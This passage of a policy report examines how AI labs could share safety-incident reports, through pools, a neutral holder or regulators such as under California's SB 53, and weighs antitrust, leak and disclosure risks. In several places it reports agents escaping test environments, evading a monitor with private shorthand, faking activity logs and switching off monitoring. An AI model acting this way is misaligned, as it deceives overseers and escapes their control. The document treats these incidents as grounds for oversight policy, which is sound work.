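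But SAFE can't compel the companies that matter most to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance, and the draft includes no safe harbour, a legal promise that a company won't suffer for what it discloses. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing threat information, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. That is weak evidence of how the labs would respond, since the companies that had joined the alliance were the most likely to be willing. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

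A large membership would hide some contributors well, such as a bank reporting trouble with a purchased coding agent, since many other members would be customers of the same kind. But a lab reporting an escape by an unreleased model would be as easy to identify among 120 members as among five, because only a few members could have had that accident. Near misses reported to SAFE raise the same difficulty, and they may be the most valuable thing it collects. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that nobody publishes accounts of agents that probed a boundary and failed (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

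### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokers. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the three companies hope to launch their body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

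The labs had originally wanted federal oversight too. That plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the federal plan, and that the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

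The authority would write rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The published plans don't settle whether it would hold any of the incident reports itself. Its enforcement powers and membership are also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably escape the first round of evaluations.

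A body like this would struggle to look neutral. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money. The planners were considering Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as a scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. As a competitor, he has an obvious interest in making that accusation, but a lab outside the founding group would have good reason to hesitate before sending its accident reports to an organisation that three rivals set up and paid for.

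The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a hub, an AI information sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Many industries, including banking, already have such centres, which collect warnings about hackers and pass them to members. The proposed centre would focus on security threats to critical infrastructure, so a lab's accident with its own agent would again be at the edge of its remit.

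### What airlines and banks have built

US airlines have pooled their safety data since 2007 through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Unlike the NASA system, ASIAS collects companies' data, including flight recordings and internal safety reports. The FAA pays for it, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, analyses the data. The National Business Aviation Association (2017) calls MITRE a trusted third party and says the arrangement reassures operators who worry about privacy. MITRE removes the operator's identity before combining the data.

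According to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*, a reference article, the founding idea was to run queries across data that stayed on airline and government servers, which meant the airlines didn't have to give all their data to a central store. A board of industry and government representatives had to authorise each analysis, so neither MITRE nor the FAA could browse the data freely. The wider body that grew out of that board includes airlines, manufacturers, crews and unions as well as the FAA (Federal Register, 2025).

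Members receive the study results and a set of benchmarks, so an airline can compare its own safety performance with an anonymous average. Even the federal accident investigator gets only summarised information, according to AVIONEWS's *US Aviation industry, FAA share safety information with NTSB*.

ASIAS started small, which is encouraging for AI labs. By its own count, it had seven stakeholders in 2007, 42 in 2012 and more than 275 in 2025. It began with about as many members as the Forum has now, so it can't have relied on large numbers to keep them anonymous. It also began with studies, and added benchmarks only in 2010, according to its history. The first study, completed in 2008, looked at cockpit warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground, and led to three safety measures the next year. A study can report where and why the warnings sound without giving a figure for any airline.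 Five labs could ask a neutral body for the same kind of answer, such as whether several of them had left an internet connection open in tests by the same supplier. A benchmark would be much riskier for them, because each lab could subtract its own figure from the pooled one.

By 2019 ASIAS's members included 47 large airlines and 88 business aircraft operators, along with universities, manufacturers and repair companies (NBAA, 2019). The programme says it has completed well over 150 studies, from which the industry voluntarily adopted 24 safety measures. It is hard to say how much safer this made flying. In *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, an article for MITRE, McCollum credits ASIAS with a large part of the US safety record. But the best-known improvement, an 83% fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents, happened before ASIAS received its charter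 in 2007.

Carmakers, which are far fewer than airlines, have copied the design. MITRE (2023) describes a partnership that lets manufacturers and the US Department of Transportation pool traffic-safety data securely. The partnership is modelled on ASIAS, which MITRE created and operates.

Banks pool something closer to an incident count through ORX, a member-owned association. Since 2002, ORX has collected records of operational losses, which are losses from fraud, mistakes, system failures and lawsuits. Roughly a hundred financial firms belong, and they report losses of €20,000 or more. ORX removes the names and returns the combined records to the banks that contribute. Members follow a common reporting standard that defines what counts as one event, and AI labs haven't yet agreed on such a definition.

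Banks also had a strong reason to join. For years, international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses, but only if the models took account of losses at other banks. A bank's losses also show up in its accounts, where auditors can find them. A near miss at Lab C wouldn't appear in its accounts, so a neutral body would have a much harder time noticing that Lab C hadn't reported it.

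### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, but a court can treat it as evidence of a secret agreement, and the exchange can itself be unlawful if it makes competitors likely to compete less. Sharing current prices, output and future plans carries the most antitrust risk, while sharing a jailbreak carries very little.

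An incident report can contain both kinds of information. Lab C's original account gave its usage as 48,000 sessions and named a model that may not have been on sale. Removing those details to protect Lab C's secrets also removes most of the antitrust risk.

How the labs respond to the report matters more. A lab takes little legal risk if it decides on its own to stop giving agents access to its main computing cluster, but an agreement among all five not to sell such agents until next year would limit what customers can buy.

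On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the idea. Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, and the suit isn't about sharing incident data. But a plaintiff in such a case would want to read whatever the labs had been sending each other.

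Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for each approach. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies issued a statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2015 Congress went further and passed an exemption for companies that exchange technical signs of an attack. The difference would matter to labs because guidance covers only what the agencies will prosecute, and it doesn't stop private customers, like the September plaintiffs, from suing. An exemption could stop those suits, but it could also protect a real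 cartel, as Gomez fears. If Congress wrote an exemption, it would have to limit it to specified kinds of safety information and exclude any agreement about what to release.

A neutral holder helps, because the labs never talk to each other directly, but it is no guarantee. In 2023 the US Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures from competing meat processors and sold them reports comparing their businesses. Buyers of chicken had alleged in an earlier case that the processors could work out whose figures were whose. (The agencies' 1996 guidance included a numerical test for when published totals were safe.)

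### Taking without giving

Even with the law settled, a lab might join a pool, read everyone else's reports and file none. Brânzei, Orlandi and Yang (2018), in *Sharing information with competitors*, modelled companies that want to learn from each other but also want to know things that the others don't. In the model, a player's score is

u = v − (the largest v among its rivals)

where v is the number of new things a player learns from the exchange. A player that learns ten things while a rival learns fourteen scores −4.

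Suppose each of the 14 incidents in the five-lab example taught the lab where it happened one lesson that no other lab knows, and a neutral body sends everything it receives to all five labs.

| Lab | Lessons it starts with | Lessons gained if all share | Score if all share | Score if it alone hides its reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | −4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 13 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | −7 | 0 |
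| D | 2 | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 14 | +1 | +1 |

Lab C has the most lessons to share and ends up with the lowest score. If it hides its seven reports, it still learns seven lessons, but Lab E now learns seven too, and Lab C's score rises to 0. Labs A, B and D can make the same calculation. Once they all hide their reports, the pool is empty, which is the collapse that Brânzei and colleagues predict for this simple design.

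Real labs surely care more about their own safety than the formula assumes. Suppose a lab gives a rival's gain only a tenth of the weight of its own. Lab C would then score 5.6 by joining and sharing its reports, 6.3 by joining and hiding them, and −0.7 by staying out while the other four carried on. It would therefore join but hide its reports. Any rivalry gives labs a reason to hide reports, but a small amount doesn't keep any of them out. The likely failure is therefore that every lab joins but the pool receives very few reports.

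The argument would support the opposite conclusion if labs wanted their rivals to learn. They may want this, since one lab's accident can lead to investigations and new laws that affect them all. But the model leaves out legal exposure, which gives a lab another reason to withhold information.

The paper's remedy is to send each player a different answer. The holder arranges the exchange so that each player gains at least as much as the harm it could do to the others by leaving. A player that contributes more gets more back. In the simplest case, with two labs, the holder could trade lessons one for one. Labs A and C would each learn four, and Lab C would keep its other three to itself.

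Brânzei and colleagues proved that a scheme of this type works for any number of players if each must contribute everything or nothing. They proved it for only three players when each can hold back part of what it knows, and left larger groups as an open problem. Five labs that can each quietly drop a report fall into that open case. The model also assumes that players can hide information but can't invent it, whereas a lab could invent an incident report.

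So a pool should base access on the same work from every member, not on the number of incidents reported. Counting incidents would shut out a lab that really had no accidents and reward one that padded its reports. The neutral body could ask all five labs to search their logs for a particular failure by a fixed date and to reply even if they found nothing. A lab that missed the date would lose access until it replied. Lab E would then have to do the search that it may never have done.

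Someone also has to be able to catch a lab that falsely reports "none". According to the paper, the all-or-nothing model is realistic when a trusted authority vouches for the inputs, or when others can verify them later and punish cheats. SAFE's rule on preserving evidence would help, because an auditor could go back to the logs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes a financial penalty, under which developers would pay a sum before joining and get it back in stages for as long as they took part in good faith. The sum would have to be very large to matter to Google.

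### Comparing the two holders

| | Rival labs hold the reports | A neutral body holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads Lab C's full account | Engineers at up to four competitors | The body's analysts |
| Who could leak it | Any of those engineers, including after a change of job | The analysts, some of whom will have worked for a lab or hope to |
| Whom a court could order to produce it | Lab C and every lab with a copy | Lab C and the body |
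| What one successful hack could expose | Whatever the labs have sent each other | Every contributor's reports, including any too sensitive to send to a rival |
| What engineers lose | Little, since they can read the details and ask questions | Whatever the analysts remove, and the time they take to do it |

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many organizations hold a copy of a report. Suppose each lab has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that reaches its safety files. If all five labs hold Lab C's report, the chance that a hacker gets it from at least one of them is about 9.6%. If only Lab C and a neutral body hold it, and the body is as secure as a lab, the chance is about 4%. The neutral body would be the worse choice only if its own chance of a break-in were above 7.8%, almost four times a lab's. A small nonprofit could well be that much easier to hack than Google, and a single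 archive of every lab's failures would attract skilled attackers, so the body's security budget matters as much as its independence.

A contract doesn't stop a court from ordering a lab to hand over a report. Someone suing Lab B over an unrelated accident could demand the reports that Lab B had received from Lab C, and Lab C could usually hope for no more than an order keeping them out of public view. A court could also demand reports from a neutral body, but they would all be in one place, where a legislature could protect them. Federal law already lets the FAA refuse public records requests for safety information that companies volunteer. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also favours protection from liability, as part of a wider system of regulation. None of the new proposals for AI labs comes with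 a law providing such protection.

A neutral body looks like the better holder for accident reports like Lab C's, as long as its money and staff don't depend on one or two of the contributors. Its analysts could ask Lab C about the shorthand, test whether other labs' monitors miss it too, and send out a warning that names nobody. But for jailbreaks, engineers need the exact text quickly, before attackers find it. The Forum's direct exchange suits that job, and the labs could keep it running alongside a neutral body for accidents.

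The neutral body can also limit what it could expose by holding less data. NASA sends the reporter's name back, so it can't leak the name or hand it to a court. ASIAS was designed to leave much of its data with the airlines and send queries to them. Lab C could likewise keep its full logs and let the body's analysts examine them on Lab C's premises, taking away only their notes. For simple counts, cryptography can remove the need for anyone to hold the pooled data, but it can't replace interviewing an engineer about what went wrong.

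## Reporting to a regulator that publishes totals

A regulator can order labs to report incidents and fine those that don't, which no voluntary pool can do. According to CalMatters, a nonprofit California news site, a Stanford group found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly reported incidents.

California's SB 53, the first law of its kind in the United States, took effect in January 2026. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly anonymized summary of labs' reports. Because other labs can read the summary, the arrangement works as a mandatory pool.

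### What a lab has to report

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI legislation, sets out four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and somebody dies or suffers an injury as a result. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves.)
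2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

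These thresholds are high. If spies copied a lab's best model and nobody got hurt, SB 53 wouldn't require the lab to report it. Late amendments limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that result in harm, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature.

Most of the 14 incidents in the five-lab example would probably fall outside the law. Lab C's agent hurt nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. The agent's private shorthand got past the monitor during ordinary work, but Lab C's lawyers could argue that the shorthand wasn't deception, or that an agent speeding up a test job doesn't demonstrate a higher risk of mass death. The lab decides whether the incident qualifies before the state sees anything.

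A report needs four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Lab C wouldn't have to name the model or explain how the agent got out, what the monitor missed, or what the lab has since fixed. This protects the lab but leaves officials with little to work on. A valid report need not answer any of the questions that Arnold and Llerena (2026) raise about the Hugging Face case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

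The lab has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, and it may correct the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the law sets no penalty for them.

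### Who can read the report

Labs and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page of Cal OES, California's emergency office. Labs' reports are exempt from the state's public records act, so journalists and rivals can't demand copies.

Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The office must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The law has no matching rule for reports about products on sale.

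The office or the Attorney General may also send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity, but they don't need the lab's consent. California's exemption doesn't bind a federal agency, whose records fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act. That act has its own exemption for confidential business information, so the report might well stay secret, but a federal official would decide.

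The law lets officials pass on some documents, but not the summaries of internal risks. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions in state laws, because assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

### What a total of three would reveal

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report may not include anything "that would compromise the trade secrets or cybersecurity of a frontier developer", or that would endanger public safety or national security. The law doesn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated". Statistical agencies usually withhold a total that comes from too few contributors, but the section of the code that Counsel Stack reproduces sets no minimum number of contributors. The trade secret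 restriction probably wouldn't keep such a total out of the report either, since a count of accidents is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret.

Suppose the report for 2027 shows that labs reported three critical safety incidents, one involving internal use. Two are already public, one at Lab A and one at Lab C, and both involved products on sale. The third must therefore be the internal incident. It happened at Lab D, which has told only the state.

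| Reader | What the reader already knows | What the reader can deduce |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | It filed one report | The internal incident was at B, C, D or E |
| Lab B | It filed none | The internal incident was at A, C, D or E |
| Lab C | It filed one report | The internal incident was at A, B, D or E |
| Lab D | It filed the internal one | A and C filed one each; B and E filed none |
| Lab E | It filed none | The internal incident was at A, B, C or D |
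| The public | Two incidents from the news | The internal incident was at one of the five |

Lab D learns every rival's exact count. Each of the other labs has four candidates and can use background knowledge to narrow the list. If Lab A's staff think Lab D is three times as likely as any other rival to have had such an accident, they will estimate the chance that it was Lab D as 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%.

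They can also guess what happened, even if the report gives no categories. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, and a death or injury would probably have reached the news, so the internal incident was most likely a model deceiving its own developer. That inference is much more damaging to Lab D than a count of one.

Other labs' public statements can reveal who filed the reports that aren't public. Labs B and E filed nothing and have good reason to tell customers so. If they both do, and Labs A and C say they filed nothing beyond the public cases, only Lab D is left as a possible source of any others. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would make such denials more believable.

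Some doubt would remain. The report covers incidents the office has reviewed, which may include reports from the public, so one of the three might not have come from a lab. A case from the news might also have fallen below the threshold and not be in the total. The office could add more doubt by leaving out the line about internal use, but that would hide the most useful fact in the report.

### Why the first report may be empty

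The first report under *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's online register of reports that agencies owe. It may contain very little. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models also fell outside the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

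Only the fourth category could have covered the Hugging Face case. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the case arguably met two of the category's requirements, because the agents may have deceived OpenAI and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, since the attack did limited financial damage and injured nobody. In late August, investigators reported, among other findings, that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Their findings make deception easier to argue than when Snow spoke. The office has held its position, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

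On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That wording would have covered the Hugging Face case but not Lab C's, where the agent never left the lab's own network.

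OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, a chief executive, points out that large companies can afford tighter security more easily than their competitors. That is a fair reason to suspect OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't show that the proposed trigger is bad.

The Legislature's session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that AB 1405 and SB 813, among the most discussed bills to become law, set up a state-recognised system of independent AI audits. The reporting gap was apparently still open on 10 November, when the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) listed making sure that labs report enough about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

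With so few reportable events, the state's totals can change a lot by chance. Suppose the five labs together have two events in an average year. Chance alone would then produce none in about one year in seven, and four or more in another one in seven. A legislator who saw the total go from none to four couldn't tell whether the labs had become more dangerous or just unlucky. Small totals are also easy to trace to individual labs, and a total of zero reveals that every lab had none.

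### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so they face the same dilemma. The three states differ mainly in how quickly labs must report and to whom.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
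| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Trigger | Four categories, three of which require harm | Same | Same | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can write its own rules. That could let New York adjust its requirements without waiting for the legislature. The office can also pass on reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Illinois, the main duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

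New York and Illinois require the same four items as California, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), however, Illinois starts its 72-hour reporting period earlier, when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A lab whose engineers had seen the warning signs would struggle to argue that the period began only when its executives understood them. Illinois also requires independent audits, which might turn up incidents that a lab hadn't reported.

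The EU's rules reach further than California's. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Labs can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Commitment 9 of the code gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody gets hurt. Meta declined to sign the code, but Article 55 still applies to it.

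Reports under the code are also fuller, covering the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause, the lab's response and any related pattern of near misses. The lab updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets and confidential business information secret, request only the data they strictly need, and protect what they hold. It also lets the Commission share confidential material with non-EU regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

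Article 55 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent of California's yearly report, and GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation either. The AI Office may end up with the world's best collection of incident reports while the labs that supplied them learn nothing from one another. Detailed reports stay protected partly because so little of the information in them is released.

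The EU has also deferred its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until late 2027 at the earliest. The delay doesn't affect Article 55, which applies to models rather than particular uses of them.

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws and a new safety institute instead of mandatory rules for high-risk AI. The UK has no dedicated AI law, so its AI Security Institute depends largely on the labs' cooperation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

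### What legal confidentiality doesn't cover

An exemption from a public records law, like a pool's contract, doesn't stop someone who sues Lab D from demanding the lab's own copy in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. California law lets an agency withhold information it received in confidence if a judge finds that secrecy matters more than the needs of the case, but that privilege belongs to the agency and doesn't cover the lab's files.

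Employees can also report safety information. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

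The definition of an incident is wider for employees than for labs, because it includes a theft of weights that damages property but injures nobody. The Attorney General must produce a separate anonymised report on employee disclosures each year, also starting on 1 January 2027. If the emergency office listed no incidents and the Attorney General listed two employee reports, readers would know that somebody inside a lab had raised an alarm that wasn't listed as a reviewed incident. With five labs, readers would soon start guessing which lab it was.

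Confidentiality rules don't stop hackers. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' earnings announcements before publication. The commission says traders made at least $4.1 million from them. A state emergency office is probably an easier target than a frontier lab. California's four-item form limits what a thief could take, but the EU's fuller reports would also reveal root causes.

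### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face case under the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

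California's suit against OpenAI could easily make labs more cautious about what they disclose. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably conclude that candid posts give plaintiffs evidence.

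OpenAI's behaviour is evidence against this. Bonta announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, yet OpenAI published the October findings and, about a month later, another research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. The state objects to what OpenAI left out as well as to what it did, so silence is legally risky too. A lab could respond by disclosing every incident or by never publishing a count, and the second is much easier. Outsiders can't count the reports that lawyers talked labs out of writing, so one lawsuit can't show how strong the deterrent is.

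Labs may have more reason for this fear under SB 53 than first appears. California separates collecting reports from punishing labs, as aviation does with NASA and the FAA. The emergency office receives the reports, and the Attorney General sues. But the law lets the Attorney General forward incident reports, which implies access to them, and in Illinois the lab must send its report directly to the Attorney General. A lab that expects a prosecutor to read its report will draft the four items as narrowly as it can.

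### Safe harbours and wider triggers

The safe harbours that GovAI recommends could protect either the report or the company that files it, and the difference matters to victims. Congress chose to protect the report in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires operators of services such as power and water to report serious hacks to the federal government within 72 hours. Plaintiffs can't obtain the report or documents written solely to prepare it in discovery, or use any of them as evidence, but they can still obtain the company's ordinary logs and emails.

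If SB 53 had the same clause, Lab C could describe its agent's escape frankly without its report becoming the basis for a lawsuit against it. A company the agent had broken into could still sue, using Lab C's logs. The clause wouldn't have blocked Bonta's suit, which relies heavily on what OpenAI said in public, but it might have given OpenAI a safer way to tell the state about the other 53 or more incidents. Full immunity for anything a lab reports would go much further and let a careless lab protect itself by reporting everything.

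GovAI also wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and events during training, testing and internal use. Its proposal would require independent investigations of the most serious cases, specify which data labs must preserve, and have regulators check that labs fix their failures and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file the reports, warns against broad triggers. It argues that many minor reports would obscure the serious ones, that vague definitions would make labs' reports inconsistent, and that the obligation could discourage voluntary sharing.

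The argument about volume looks weak for an industry this small. Even if five labs each reported 80 incidents a year, a regulator would receive about eight a week, a tiny fraction of what NASA's aviation system handles. The Forum has a stronger case if the reporting trigger is so loose that it covers every successful jailbreak. The Forum is also right about inconsistency, which calls for a careful definition of an incident and a common way of counting. A regulator with rulemaking power could set both and revise them.

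There is little evidence on whether mandatory reporting crowds out voluntary sharing. In 2026 the trigger for mandatory reporting was too narrow to have had that effect, yet the useful warning that July came from OpenAI's public announcement, not from the labs' voluntary agreement.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a compromise in which many events would require a light report but few would trigger demanding duties. A lab would send a short notice first and the details after it had dealt with the emergency, and routine matters could wait for a periodic report. Sending the details later also addresses the Forum's complaint that tight deadlines produce premature accounts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a separate design decision. A non-regulatory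 agency looks better for near misses, since the lab has done no harm yet and has the most to lose by reporting voluntarily.

Requiring labs to report more kinds of incidents would ease this problem but not remove it. If SB 53 covered all the incidents in the five-lab example, the annual total would be about 56 (14 a quarter), and a couple of news stories would no longer account for most of it. Each lab could still subtract its own count to get the combined count for the other four.

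The emergency office may not need to publish a count. SB 53 requires "information" about the incidents, and a description of what went wrong might be enough. "An agent found a working password in an old log; check yours" would help Lab A's engineers more than the number three, and they couldn't subtract their own incidents from it to work out how many their rivals had reported.

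## Checking a table of totals against disclosure rules

A regulator or neutral body can test counts before publishing them, since a total can expose a single company. National statistical offices have the same problem when they publish an industry's turnover. They use disclosure control, a set of arithmetical rules for deciding which figures to withhold.

The 14 incidents in the earlier example are too few to show how the rules work. Suppose instead that the five labs send a neutral body these figures for one year, and that the body plans to publish only the last column.

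| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving a test environment | 40 | 25 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
| Attempted weight thefts | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Attempts at biological misuse | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| All incidents | 52 | 40 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 117 |

Biological misuse here means a user trying to get a model's help with a biological weapon.

### What the rules guard against

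Disclosure rules protect companies from well-informed competitors, according to *Magnitude tabular data*, a technical guide for statistical offices. If a region has only two mining companies, for example, each can subtract its own turnover from the published total to find the other's. A company that notices this may refuse to answer the next survey or send in false figures, and a lab in a data pool could do the same.

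Some US agencies don't check plain counts. For example, according to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a review of 14 agencies up to 2004, the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the number of US companies' foreign affiliates in each country without testing it. Each affiliate adds exactly one to that number. The 80 escapes are also a count, but each lab contributed between 2 and 40 of them, so the total needs the same checks as turnover.

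### Three tests for each total

Under the threshold rule, an office withholds any total with fewer than three contributors. All five labs contributed to the total of 80 escapes, so it passes. The total of 7 thefts fails because only B and E reported any. It would pass if labs reporting zero counted as contributors, so the neutral body has to decide in advance whether they do. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service counts only nonzero reports, which is the safer choice for labs too. If the theft total were published, Lab E could subtract its own 1 from the 7 and learn that its four rivals had 6 in total. If A, C and D had publicly denied any attempts, E would know that all 6 were at B.

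Under the dominance rule, an office withholds a total if one or two contributors supply too much of it. Suppose the limit for the two largest contributors is 85%. A and B supplied 65 of the 80 escapes, or 81%, so the total passes.

The p-percent rule measures how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure. An office withholds a total X if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions. The second-largest contributor can make the closest estimate, so the rule tests what that company could learn. Lab B subtracts its 25 from the 80 and finds that A had at most 55. A really had 40, so B's figure is 15 too high, and that 15 is what C, D and E reported between them. It equals 37.5% of A's 40, so the total passes for any p up to 37.5.

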